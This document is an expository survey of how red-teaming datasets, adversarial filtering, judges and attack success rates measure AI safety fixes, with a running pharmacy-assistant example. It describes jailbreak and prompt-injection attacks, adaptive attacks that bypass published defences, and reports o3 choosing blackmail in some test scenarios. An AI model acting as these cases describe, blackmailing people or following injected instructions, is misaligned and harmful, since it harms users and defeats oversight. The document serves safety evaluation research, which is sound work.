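*Adversarial filtering* starts from an existing test and removes the items that a chosen model, called the *adversary*, finds easy. Test builders do this when most models score so high that the test can hardly tell them apart. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, asked whether the choice of adversary affects how other models compare. They adapted a filtering algorithm called AFLite, which works in four steps:

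1. Train the adversary briefly on a small part of the training data. Then use it to turn every item into a *representation*, a list of numbers that encodes what the model has picked up about the text.
2. Train 64 weak classifiers on these representations, each on a different random subset of the training items. A weak classifier can do well only if the adversary's representation already makes the answer easy to read off.
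3. Have all 64 classifiers answer every test item, and remove an item if at least 48 of them (75 per cent) get it right.
4. Remove easy training items by a similar rule, then repeat from step 2 with what is left, until a round finds too few easy training items to continue.

The test items never enter the classifiers' training. In most cases, the first round alone removed more than half of them.

Phang and colleagues used 18 models as adversaries, one at a time, and tested all 18 on each filtered set. They did this for four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. They trained the tested copies of the models separately from the copies that did the filtering, so a model's score on the set it had filtered did not simply reflect the errors of one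 training run.

On the full MNLI test, most models scored between 80 and 90 per cent. On the version filtered with the strongest adversary, a version of the DeBERTa model, none scored above 45 per cent, and guessing would give about 33. The ranking of the models also changed with the adversary. On the common-sense tests, the stronger models still tended to score higher, but their exact order varied.

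A model did especially badly when it and the adversary came from the same pretrained model. In that case, nearly every model ranked several places lower than on the full test, and none ranked higher. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at or near the bottom.

### Noise or bias

Phang and colleagues offer a less worrying explanation for the unstable rankings. A stronger adversary leaves a larger share of items that are too hard for every model, so all the models are closer to guessing. On MNLI and SNLI, the models' scores were between about 35 and 45 per cent, where a few lucky answers can change the ranking.

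A rough calculation supports this. If 18 models are spread evenly over 10 percentage points, neighbours are about 0.6 points apart. If 1,000 items survive the filter (an invented figure), the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 2 points, so neighbours would often swap places by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found the same crowding when it compared 21 language models as judges. On one benchmark, their agreement scores were also 0.6 points apart on average, so small differences produced large changes in rank.

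To separate noise from bias, researchers could filter several times with the same adversary, using a new batch of items each time. If the order changes as much between these repeats as it does between adversaries, noise is enough to explain the differences between adversaries. If each adversary consistently produces its own order, the filter is biased. Phang and colleagues ran each filter three times, but they report averages over the runs, which reduce the noise but don't show how large it was.

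Researchers can check a ranking with less work by using the *bootstrap*, drawing many random samples from the existing items and counting how often two models swap places. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) used it on a safety benchmark with six models and 12 wordings of the judge's instructions. The models in the middle of the ranking often swapped, while the safest and the least safe kept their places in at least 99 per cent of samples. The study used only one response per prompt, so it did not measure how results vary when a model is run again.

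Noise does not explain the penalty for sharing a pretrained model with the adversary. Random reshuffling pulls every model towards the middle of the ranking, so models in the lower half should usually have risen, but none did.

More recent studies looked for family effects when models write the test items. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) found that models from four families did almost no better or worse on items written by their own family. In *SemVerBench* (2026), a test about software version numbers, the only significant difference was that Gemini scored 70.0 per cent on items from its own family and 83.9 per cent on items from the others. With several models in the comparison, one result of that size could easily be chance. Neither study contradicts Phang and colleagues, since writing an item is different from keeping it because a particular model gets it wrong.

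### Faulty items that look hard

A model can also fail an item because the official answer is wrong or debatable. For example, some readers would say that "Many people in town had a cough" follows from "The chemist sold out of cough syrup by noon," and others would disagree.

Five people had labelled each MNLI test item, so Phang and colleagues could measure how often the labellers agreed. Average agreement was 88.5 per cent on the full test but only about 73 per cent on the items left after filtering with the strongest adversary, so the filter had kept a disproportionate number of items that people disagree about. Some of these may be difficult but sound, and the experiment cannot distinguish them from ambiguous or mislabelled ones. Phang and colleagues think such items can still be useful if the scoring reflects the spread of human opinion, which a simple percentage of correct answers does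 not do.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured the problem more directly with 66 image classifiers and 50,000 pictures whose labels people had later rechecked. The labels were wrong for 11.1 per cent of all the pictures, but for 61 per cent of the 1,892 that every classifier failed. By these figures, about one in five of the mislabelled pictures fell in this group, compared with fewer than one in fifty of the correctly labelled ones. Only 11 per cent of the group were correctly labelled pictures of a single kind of object, which are what the builder of a hard test would want.

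This does not happen to every filtered test. ImageNet-A, a collection of pictures that a classifier got wrong, seems to have about 10 per cent wrong labels, no more than the ordinary test. After the filtering, its builders had people pick out clear pictures of single objects. When Guo applied the same filtering rule to other pictures without that step, 24 per cent of the remaining pictures had wrong labels, which suggests that the human check helped. Wrong labels also don't always ruin a comparison. Correcting them in part of another hard test, ImageNet-Hard, moved the top ten models by at most two places in the ranking.

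Text benchmarks have a similar problem. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that in four well-known benchmarks, the share of flawed questions was larger than leading models' reported error rates. On tests like these, many of the remaining "failures" may come from errors in the test.

A safety test uses the judge's verdict in place of a label. Suppose the pharmacy's script flags "never take twelve tablets" as an overdose recommendation. The prompt joins the failure set even though the assistant gave a correct warning. If the assistant still gives that warning after the fix, the script counts the fix as unsuccessful. If the new paragraph makes the assistant stop mentioning tablet counts, the script counts the fix as successful even though it removed good advice. A person should therefore check the prompts in a failure set before anyone uses them to measure a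 fix, especially prompts that fail under every version of the assistant.

### Paying people to fool a model

In *adversarial data collection*, people try to write new items that make a model fail, and the model answers them live. This is closer to red-teaming than filtering is. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) introduced *Dynabench*, a web platform for this work, and argued that the worst case matters more than the average for systems in critical roles. They also pointed out that ordinary tests had stopped revealing weaknesses. Models that scored above 90 per cent on SNLI and MNLI could not exceed 50 per cent on later rounds of similar questions written to fool them.

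Developers may want to train on such questions as well as test on them. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) studied the effect of this training in a randomised experiment, reported in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They recruited 984 crowdworkers, 741 of whom wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages that contained the answers. They randomly assigned the writers to fool a model called BERT, to fool another called ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model present. All three groups used the same 10,000 passages and received base pay of $0.75 for five questions. Writers with a model to fool earned another $0.15 for each question it answered incorrectly, so they could double their pay.

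The researchers built training sets from this material, with equal numbers of questions for each passage. They trained three models on these sets and repeated each experiment ten times. The table shows the percentage of answers from one of the models, RoBERTa, that exactly matched the reference.

| Test questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
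| New questions that fooled BERT | 49.2 | 42.9 |
| New ordinary questions | 67.9 | 74.4 |
| Earlier adversarial test, built against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 12.8 |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 33.8 | 44.0 |
| BioASQ (biomedical text) | 35.6 | 41.3 |
| DROP (numerical reasoning, built adversarially) | 34.1 | 24.4 |

Each kind of training worked better on its own kind of question. Kaushik and colleagues also tested the models on 12 outside datasets, including the last three in the table. After training on the questions that fooled BERT, RoBERTa did worse on all of them except DROP. But training ELECTRA on questions that people had written to fool it gave no gain on the earlier adversarial tests. Adding the original training data also narrowed many of the gaps.

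This is directly relevant to fixes that developers train on prompts found by red teams. Suppose the pharmacy trains its assistant on the testers' 100 prompts, then tests it on 100 more from the same testers. The score could rise while the assistant gets worse at answering ordinary customers' questions. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies a related design to safety training, comparing the hardest prompts with random ones while keeping the training responses fixed.

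The types of question help to explain the result. In samples of equal size, 148 of the ordinary writers' questions began with "when", compared with 103 from the people trying to fool BERT. Only 50 of the questions that fooled it began with "when". BERT was probably good at questions about dates, so the workers learned to avoid them, and keeping only the questions that fooled it removed more of them. The bonus changed the mix of question types twice, with the effects that the formula for a wrong mix predicts.

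Training on a random selection of the adversarial group's questions usually worked better than training only on the successful ones. If the same is true of safety training, a team that throws away its unsuccessful attacks may be losing useful training data.

Kiela and colleagues anticipated many of these difficulties. They accept that adversarial collection may produce unnatural questions that depend too heavily on the model people are trying to fool. They advise testing on both adversarial and ordinary data, preferably with ordinary data from natural sources. They also advise keeping the tests from earlier rounds, since a newer model may fail again on something an older one had learned.

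They also suggest using several different models as targets at once. This should reduce the penalty for any one of them, but if an item counts only when every model fails it, a larger share of the items can have wrong labels. In Guo's experiment, 28 per cent of the pictures that one classifier failed had wrong labels, and the share was more than twice as high among those that all 66 failed. On Dynabench, other people verify the examples that fool the model, which should catch many of the faulty ones.

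### Choosing among existing tests

The choice of tests can change a ranking even when nobody has selected the items for difficulty. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) re-ranked about 55 models using different subsets of SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different top-ranked models, and almost 60 of the 70 gave differing orders for the top three or top five.

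"Lottery" is a slight exaggeration, because 70 random draws from 55 models would produce far more than six winners. The tasks did separate a small leading group from the rest. Many of the models were variations on the same architecture, so their scores were probably close. Still, a researcher who wanted a particular model in that group to win could have found four reasonable-looking tasks on which it came first.

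Safety tests can disagree in the same way. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, ranked the same models with several widely used tests for social bias and got very different orders. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that after Llama-8B was trained on school mathematics problems, it gave harmful responses much less often than the original model on one benchmark, SORRY-Bench, but more often on part of another, BeaverTails-Intent.

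The Llama result is close to the pharmacy's problem because it compares one model before and after a change. However, the mathematics training was not a safety fix, and the two benchmarks differ in more than how their builders found the prompts. The result shows that the direction of a measured effect can depend on the test, but not that the way the builders found the prompts caused the difference.

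### From comparing models to comparing fixes

The penalty for sharing a model with the adversary probably applies to safety fixes too, because the pharmacy's old assistant was in effect the adversary for its failure set. A fix that retrains the whole model might avoid more of the old failures than one that adds a paragraph, just because it changes the assistant more, even if both are equally good at preventing overdoses. A fairer comparison would use prompts that testers had collected from an unrelated assistant, so that neither version had shaped the set.

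The same concern applies when developers compare models from different companies. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) built a medical safety test from harmful questions, keeping a question only if at least two of five models refused it. Two of those five, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also among the 22 models that later took the test. Because the filter keeps questions that models handle safely, it should favour those two if it has any effect. The final test places the questions in longer conversations, which may weaken any advantage.

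The size of the 2021 effects does not carry over to assistants that write free text. Phang and colleagues studied models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, which they trained for one task with a fixed set of answers. Free-text answers have no equivalent of the 33 per cent accuracy that guessing gives on MNLI. Scores for safety fixes can still bunch together if nearly all the fixes stop almost every failure in the set, or almost none, and their order would then be just as unreliable. Phang and colleagues also have less evidence on adversarial collection, the method closest to red-teaming, because people have built few datasets against different models.

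A ranking of models also leaves out what the pharmacy's managers need most, which is the amount by which a fix reduces failures.

Researchers could adapt Phang and colleagues' design to measure how much that amount depends on the search. They would collect failure sets from several assistants, using several discovery methods, and add a random sample of real conversations. They would then test every fix and the unfixed version on every set, and repeat the whole collection at least once to see how much the results change by chance.

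## Red-teaming practice and what attack success rates measure

The people who build red-teaming datasets decide which harms to include, which prompts to keep and how to score the answers. A developer who later tests a safety fix on one of these datasets relies on those decisions, often without knowing what they were.

### How practitioners build failure sets

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed twelve people who had built red-teaming datasets for language models and ten who had reused other people's datasets in research. They found 107 suitable people by searching public platforms for datasets and papers, then ranked them by the downloads, GitHub stars and citations of their work. They invited the top 76, and 22 accepted.

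Twenty of the 22 participants saw red-teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts and judged their work by its success rate, coverage and variety. The other two treated it as detecting offensive or contradictory text. Nineteen participants worked only with single exchanges of one prompt and one answer, although some participants said that failures are easier to provoke in a longer conversation. A dataset of single exchanges would miss, for example, a pharmacy customer who asks about a painkiller and mentions a cold remedy three messages later.

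Participants who reused a dataset usually inherited its definition of harm. Two took their harmful instructions from AdvBench, a widely used list of requests that models should refuse. Another used BeaverTails, which sorts malicious questions into 14 categories, and found that most of its entries reworded the same few harmful actions. Other choices depended more on personal judgment. One participant favoured prompts about illegal activity over fake celebrity news because he thought they were more serious. Another deleted 100 copyright prompts from the HarmBench benchmark because he disagreed with their labels.

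One participant used a moderation tool to pick adversarial prompts from existing conversations, then kept only those whose answers a second classifier rated as harmful. The resulting set contains failures that both tools can detect, along with some acceptable answers that the classifier misjudged. If a developer later tests a fix on these prompts with the same classifier, it will not repeat some of those mistakes, and the resulting drop in measured failures will be wrongly attributed to the fix.

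Participants were often unsure what to count as a failure. They mentioned bomb-making instructions that were pure fiction, answers that began with a refusal and then complied, and song lyrics that might breach copyright. Eight participants included some human review of the answers. No participant had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science.

Fifteen of the 22 participants were PhD students, and only three of the 16 people invited from industry took part, so the findings apply more to public datasets than to AI companies' internal tests. The evidence is also limited to what participants said they did. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues chose interviews because much of this work is confidential and watching people rarely reveals their reasons. To discourage flattering recollections, they read the participants' publications beforehand and asked about specific decisions.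 They did not measure how much any of those decisions changed a success rate.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found the same habit of borrowing in 76 red-teaming papers from major conferences and journals. Because it reviewed published papers, its findings don't depend on anyone's memory. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the model that judged the answers, and 23 gave none. The two studies share their lead researchers, so they are not fully independent.

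Red-teaming exercises inside companies have varied at least as much. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six publicly reported exercises, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. Some had a narrow aim, such as finding national security risks, while in others the testers looked for anything "harmful". The testers were invited specialists, crowdworkers, conference visitors or other language models. Only three of the exercises led to published examples of failures, and the full set of attacks, 38,961 in total, was published for only one.

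Feffer and colleagues could use only what the companies had disclosed, and developers have long since replaced the models. One observation probably still applies because it concerns how people test. Testers with little time kept returning to risk areas where failures were easy to produce, and harder areas may have gone untested. A deadline can therefore unintentionally skew a set of failures toward those that are easy to produce.

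Tests that use whole scenarios involve still more choices. In mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house alignment tests on each other's public models. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) write that designing such scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom". In their main test, an auditor model acted out scenarios from 250 seed prompts, in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. They call the seeds "fairly arbitrary" and say that the absolute scores are not meaningful, but they think clear differences between models generally reflect real differences in behaviour.

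Another of their results suggests some caution about the differences. In many of the tests with seeds, OpenAI's o3 model did as well as Anthropic's models or better. When a second auditor chose its own lines of questioning, o3 no longer had an advantage over the Claude 4 models. This auditor also ran on a different model, held mostly short conversations and mainly found cases of misuse, so the lack of seeds may not explain the change.

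### What a success rate estimates

An attack success rate is an estimate, and Chouldechova and colleagues argue that testers need to say what it estimates by specifying three things. The *goal distribution* gives the harmful things people might try to get from the system and the probability of each. The *success criterion* determines which responses count as harmful. The *conditions* include what attackers know, what access they have and how many attempts they may make.

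The attack success probability is the chance that an attack achieves a goal drawn from a given distribution, as judged by a set criterion and under specified conditions. Testers cannot observe this probability directly, so they estimate it using a list of prompts in place of the goal distribution and a judge in place of the criterion. The accuracy of the rate they report depends on how well the prompts represent the distribution and how closely the judge's decisions match the criterion.

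Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing rates. The first, *conceptual coherence*, is that the underlying quantities must be worth comparing. Their example is a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Adding patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless. The second, *measurement validity*, is that each rate must accurately measure its own quantity. To measure the effect of a fix, testers therefore need the same goals, criterion and conditions before and after it, and their prompts and judge must work equally well both times.

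Repeating an identical procedure does not guarantee that the test is equally hard for every model. Developers may have trained a new version on the test prompts after the earlier version was tested. In the cross-company exercise, Bowman and colleagues gave every model the same text format for using software tools, which they had designed for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6 per cent of transcripts, almost certainly because the format was unfamiliar.

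The procedure doesn't always have to be identical. For example, a test for toxic speech in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but it should apply the same definition of toxicity in both.

### One try or many

Despite its name, an attack success rate usually gives the share of goals that attackers achieve, not the share of attacks that work. It therefore depends on how many tries each goal gets. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

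1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If a goal counts as achieved when at least one of K independent tries succeeds, and each try succeeds with probability p = 0.01, then with K = 392 the goal has a 0.98 probability of being counted as achieved.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own attack method and 0.31 for an established one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new method could pick the most promising of 392 responses for each goal, while the older method got only one response. The new method may still be better, but the two rates don't establish that.

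Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in a large comparison by Chu and colleagues, which gave 17 attack methods about 50 tries per goal but gave the unaltered requests only one. They sent the same 160 unaltered requests 50 times each to one of the tested models, Llama 2 7B Chat. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one of the 50 responses counted as a success. In the published comparison, the best attack method had reached 88 per cent on that model, and most of the others were below 60. The 83 and 88 per cent figures come from different judges, so they are not directly comparable, although the researchers expect the two judges to agree on most answers. The result also concerns only one older model under particular settings.

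The choice of K can change the measured effect of a fix just as much. Suppose a fix lowers each try's chance of success from 10 per cent to 1 per cent for every goal.

| Tries per goal | Success rate before the fix | Success rate after the fix | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 90% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 85% |
| 50 | 99% | 39% | 60% |
| 392 | 100% | 98% | 2% |

All four results are correct. The first is most relevant to a customer who asks once, and the others matter more if someone is willing to keep trying. A developer who reports only "a 90 per cent reduction" leaves out the number readers need to interpret it.

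The average success rate per try does not determine the success rate over K tries, which also depends on how success varies across goals. Suppose that attacks succeed every time for one goal in five and never for the rest. The success rate is 20 per cent whether the attacker gets one try or ten. If attacks instead succeed a fifth of the time for every goal, the rate is 20 per cent for one try but 89 per cent for ten. A fix that turned the first pattern into the second would appear to have no effect on a one-try test and to do serious harm on a ten-try test. Chouldechova and colleagues observed a similar pattern in two Llama 2 models. Across most settings, the one-try rate stayed near 20 per cent while the rate for 49 tries changed considerably.

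Papers sometimes use the same label for different measures of attack success. Some use "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one attack works, while others use it for the success rate of the single best attack. If five attacks each worked on a different fifth of the goals, the first definition would give 100 per cent and the second 20 per cent.

Chouldechova and colleagues report that papers often define attack success rates ambiguously and omit the calculation from the code they publish. Other researchers can rarely correct the figures unless the testers kept a detailed record of individual responses.

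### When a fix changes the judge's errors

Judges make two kinds of error. They miss some real failures, and they wrongly count some acceptable answers as failures. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. If the true failure rate is a, the expected measured rate is

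TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 0.5. The judge is right about 80 per cent of the answers from each, yet the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46. It catches 90 per cent of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 30 per cent of its acceptable answers, compared with 76 per cent and 16 per cent for the second. The scores are not comparable, even though the judge is equally accurate on both systems, because it overcounts the first system's failures and undercounts the second's.

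The two systems could be the pharmacy's assistant before and after a fix. Suppose the new paragraph makes the assistant end every answer by recommending a pharmacist but prevents no overdoses. A judge model may pass more answers, both harmful and harmless, because the recommendation makes them seem cautious. The measured rate would fall from 0.60 to 0.46, which would look like a 23 per cent improvement. Half of that drop would come from overdoses the judge now misses and half from false alarms it no longer raises.

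A judge whose error rates stay the same can instead make a fix look less effective than it is. If the judge catches 90 per cent of failures and flags 30 per cent of acceptable answers, a fix that cuts the true failure rate from 0.5 to 0.05 will lower the measured rate from 0.60 to 0.33. The fix has removed 90 per cent of the failures, but the measured rate falls by only 45 per cent because most of the remaining flags are false alarms.

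Testers who know the error rates can recover the true rate by rearranging the formula:

a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The pharmacy needs to know the judge's error rates for each version separately. For the assistant that now recommends a pharmacist, the correct calculation is (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5. Using the old version's error rates would give about 0.27, and the pharmacy would wrongly conclude that overdoses had nearly halved. To avoid this, a pharmacist could check a random sample of answers from each version, including some that the judge passed. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and attack method, which they say studies rarely do.

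Wan and colleagues measured how much such errors can vary. They used 520 harmful requests from AdvBench to test two attack methods on Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which produced 2,080 responses. Eight automated judges then scored the same responses. The first author also labelled all 1,040 responses from one of the attacks by hand, following a written guideline.

By the human labels, that attack succeeded on 4.2 per cent of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0 per cent of those to Llama-3, which is no clear difference. The eight judges' rates ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent. The two models' rates were within one percentage point of each other for six judges, but the other two judges disagreed about which model had the higher rate. The counts in the table are calculated from the figures that Wan and colleagues report.

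| Judge | Model | Labelled failures caught | Acceptable answers flagged | Judge's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | Llama-2 | 17 of 22 | 6 of 498 | 4.4% |
| HarmBench classifier | Llama-3 | 10 of 26 | 0 of 494 | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Llama-2 | 7 of 22 | 11 of 498 | 3.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Llama-3 | 6 of 26 | 34 of 494 | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier caught 77 per cent of the labelled failures from Llama-2 but only 38 per cent of those from Llama-3, mostly because it missed misinformation such as fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged acceptable answers from Llama-3 about three times as often as those from Llama-2. Only the difference for OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

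Nearly all of OpenAI Moderation's false alarms on Llama-3 were refusals, usually of requests for help with bombs or other weapons. The tool scores an answer without the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned the danger. If the developers reworded these 32 refusals so that the tool no longer flagged them, its count of flagged Llama-3 answers would fall by 80 per cent, from 40 to 8, but no failures would have been prevented.

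A classifier's overall rate can also look plausible when many of its individual flags are wrong. Across both models, OpenAI Moderation flagged 5.6 per cent of responses, fairly close to the 4.6 per cent that humans labelled as failures. But 45 of its 58 flags were on responses that humans had labelled acceptable. A fix that removed every human-labelled failure and changed nothing else would therefore reduce the number of flags by only 22 per cent.

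Judges sometimes disagree because they define failure differently, not because one of them is mistaken. Some count any answer that does not refuse as a failure, while others require content that could plausibly cause harm. When Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two judges flagged it for violence and two others treated it as parody. The scoring cutoff also affects the failure rate. On one judge's scale of 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6 per cent when scores of 3 or more counted as failures and 1.3 per cent when only a 5 did.

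These results come from two older models and one English dataset, and another person might have labelled some answers differently. The experiment also compares different models rather than the same model before and after a fix. Large differences were more robust to the choice of judge. One attack method was far more successful than the other under all eight judges, although the measured gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. A bad judge may therefore still correctly rank two fixes that differ greatly in effectiveness, but give a poor estimate of how much better one is.

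Even a large gap between two models' attack success rates can reverse when the judge changes. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a language model judged the same attack, the rates were 64 per cent for Haiku and 36 per cent for Sonnet.

### "Harmful" prompts that break no policy

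Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate would not be useful if the prompts were harmless. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 prompts to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, ten for each of 16 categories. Even without an attack, 31 to 52 per cent of the prompts succeeded, depending on the model. In a few categories, such as adult content, the rate reached 80 per cent or more.

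Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found that many were innocent. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and another was a question about how subscriptions to adult websites work. They then compared the ten prompts on political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Many of the prompts were only questions about whether the model *could* do something forbidden. One was about whether it could produce campaign materials for different demographic groups. Llama 3 answered yes and requested details, in a reply that appeared to be about a marketing campaign.

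This audit covers one category in one dataset, and people could reasonably disagree about the borderline cases, so it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. The interview participant who removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench had a similar complaint about another dataset.

Including innocent requests in a failure set can favour fixes that make a model refuse more often. Suppose the set contains 60 harmful requests and 40 innocent ones, and the judge counts every answer as a failure. A fix that blocks all the harmful requests and still answers the innocent ones gets a measured effect of 60 per cent, while a fix that refuses everything gets 100 per cent, even though the first is better for users.

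Comparisons between categories have a related weakness. If a fix removes 80 per cent of fraud failures and 40 per cent of hate speech failures, the fraud prompts may have been easier to block. Chouldechova and colleagues note that dataset builders have no principled way to make prompts equally difficult across categories. They consider such comparisons reasonable when the prompts come from real users, in the proportions users send them.

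### Fixed tests and adapted tests

A red team can test a fix with attacks that existed before it or design new attacks against it, and the results can be very different. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. They achieved success rates above 90 per cent against most of them, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of the 12.

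The low and high rates can both be accurate, because they describe different conditions. A fixed test measures how often known attacks succeed against a defence, while an adapted test measures how often attacks succeed after attackers have changed them to get around it. Developers are mistaken when they use a low rate from a fixed test to claim that a defence will withstand attackers who adapt to it.

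Adapted tests can also be unfair. If a red team spends a month studying the new version of a system but only reruns old attacks on the previous version, the two attack success rates are not comparable, and the fix may look useless or even harmful. A better comparison would give the testers the same time and resources to attack each version. They would probably use different attacks on each, just as the Canadian test would use different prompts in each language.

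Red-teaming results should include how much effort the attacks took, because the success rate does not measure it. Two fixes may both fail in 90 per cent of cases, one after an afternoon's work and the other after a month's, and that difference would matter a great deal to some attackers.

An adapted test provides little information about accidental failures. A paragraph added as a safety fix might still prevent most accidental overdoses among customers, even if a skilled attacker can bypass it every time.

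### Red-teaming without a rate

Most of these objections apply only when testers turn their results into percentages. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof", which produces examples of bad behaviour, including kinds nobody had thought to look for. Such examples require no goal distribution or agreed number of tries, but someone must still confirm that each answer was a failure, so an unclear standard of harm remains a problem.

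A failure that testers find is still valid if they chose their prompts arbitrarily. Looking for the easiest failures is also a sensible use of testers' time, as long as nobody treats the results as a survey of all the risks. Feffer and colleagues object mainly to treating results that way, and write that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

Examples can also refute a claim about a fix. If the pharmacy announced that its assistant no longer recommended overdoses, any one of the 26 prompts that still get it to do so would disprove the claim.

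In one set of hand-built scenarios, designed so that a model might decide to do something harmful, Bowman and colleagues found that o3 resorted to blackmail in 9 per cent of samples and o4-mini in 1 per cent. They advise against using such figures to rank models, partly because models that did not take the expected harmful action often did something else wrong. Similarly, a model that stops blackmailing people in these scenarios after a fix may have switched to another harmful action, and testers would have to read the transcripts to find out.

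## Trials of interventions across different sets of failures

Developers can learn how much a fix's measured effect depends on the failures used to test it by trying the same fix on several sets of failures built in different ways. Few published trials do this for safety fixes. The largest, from 2026, tunes safety training on some tests and measures the results on others. Two more trials from that year study *agents*, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. These trials cover task failures, such as wrong answers and broken spreadsheets, rather than unsafe behaviour, but they are useful because they record which failures each fix repaired and which successes it turned into failures, which safety trials seldom do.

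### Tuning safety training on several tests at once

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents as safety researchers. Each agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed a way to train one kind of failure out of a smaller model, trained that model for about 30 minutes on a single processor, received a score and tried again. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. The ten failures included deception, compliance with jailbreaks, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it was only supposed to read.

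For each failure, the agents tried to raise a score based on three to five benchmarks. Another benchmark, which they never saw, served as a held-out test. Three tests of general ability screened out methods that made the model much less capable.

The measure of success on each benchmark was the *closed fraction*:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) / (best possible score − score before)

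If a model handles 60 per cent of a benchmark's prompts safely before training and 80 per cent afterwards, the method has closed half of the gap to a perfect score. A closed fraction of 0 means no change, 1 means a perfect score, and a negative value means the model got worse. When the score is the share of safe responses, the closed fraction equals the share of failures that training removed, so it is a measured effect in the sense used for the pharmacy.

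The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap they closed on each benchmark. Because this mean multiplies the fractions together, a method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third scores zero, although its ordinary average is 60 per cent, while a method that closes 30 per cent on all three scores 30 per cent. An agent therefore could not score well by fixing only the easiest failures.

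The held-out tests differed from the tuning benchmarks to varying degrees. For prompt injection, the held-out test moved the attack to a new setting in which the model used software tools. For power seeking and privacy, the held-out test was another part of a benchmark the agents had already tuned on, such as a new set of text-adventure games. Those two tests are therefore weaker evidence about failures from a new source.

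For all ten failures, the method with the highest tuning score also beat the untrained model on the held-out test. If the methods had no real effect on that test, this would happen about once in a thousand times. The result shows that these methods helped on the held-out test, but not that they helped as much as they did in tuning.

For each failure, Chen and colleagues then picked the leading method with the best held-out score and tested it in two further ways. They applied it to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large and ran Petri audits, in which a judge graded the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. Petri was the cleaner test because nobody had used its results to choose a method.

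### Tuning on one test

The study's online version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports results from when the agents had only one benchmark to tune on. A team working on prompt injection found a method that closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on its own benchmark. The same method widened the gap by 11.9 per cent on a second prompt-injection benchmark and closed 2.0 per cent of it on a third.

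The agents saw the benchmark's scores but never its questions, so the model could not have memorised the questions. Even so, over many attempts the agents kept whatever raised the score, and most of what they kept worked only on that benchmark.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, with each team tuning on a different benchmark. In total, 405 methods passed the checks on ability and needless refusals. The best method from a typical agent closed 69.3, 24.2 or 79.2 per cent of the gap, depending on the benchmark. When the researchers tried each team's best method on the other measures, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

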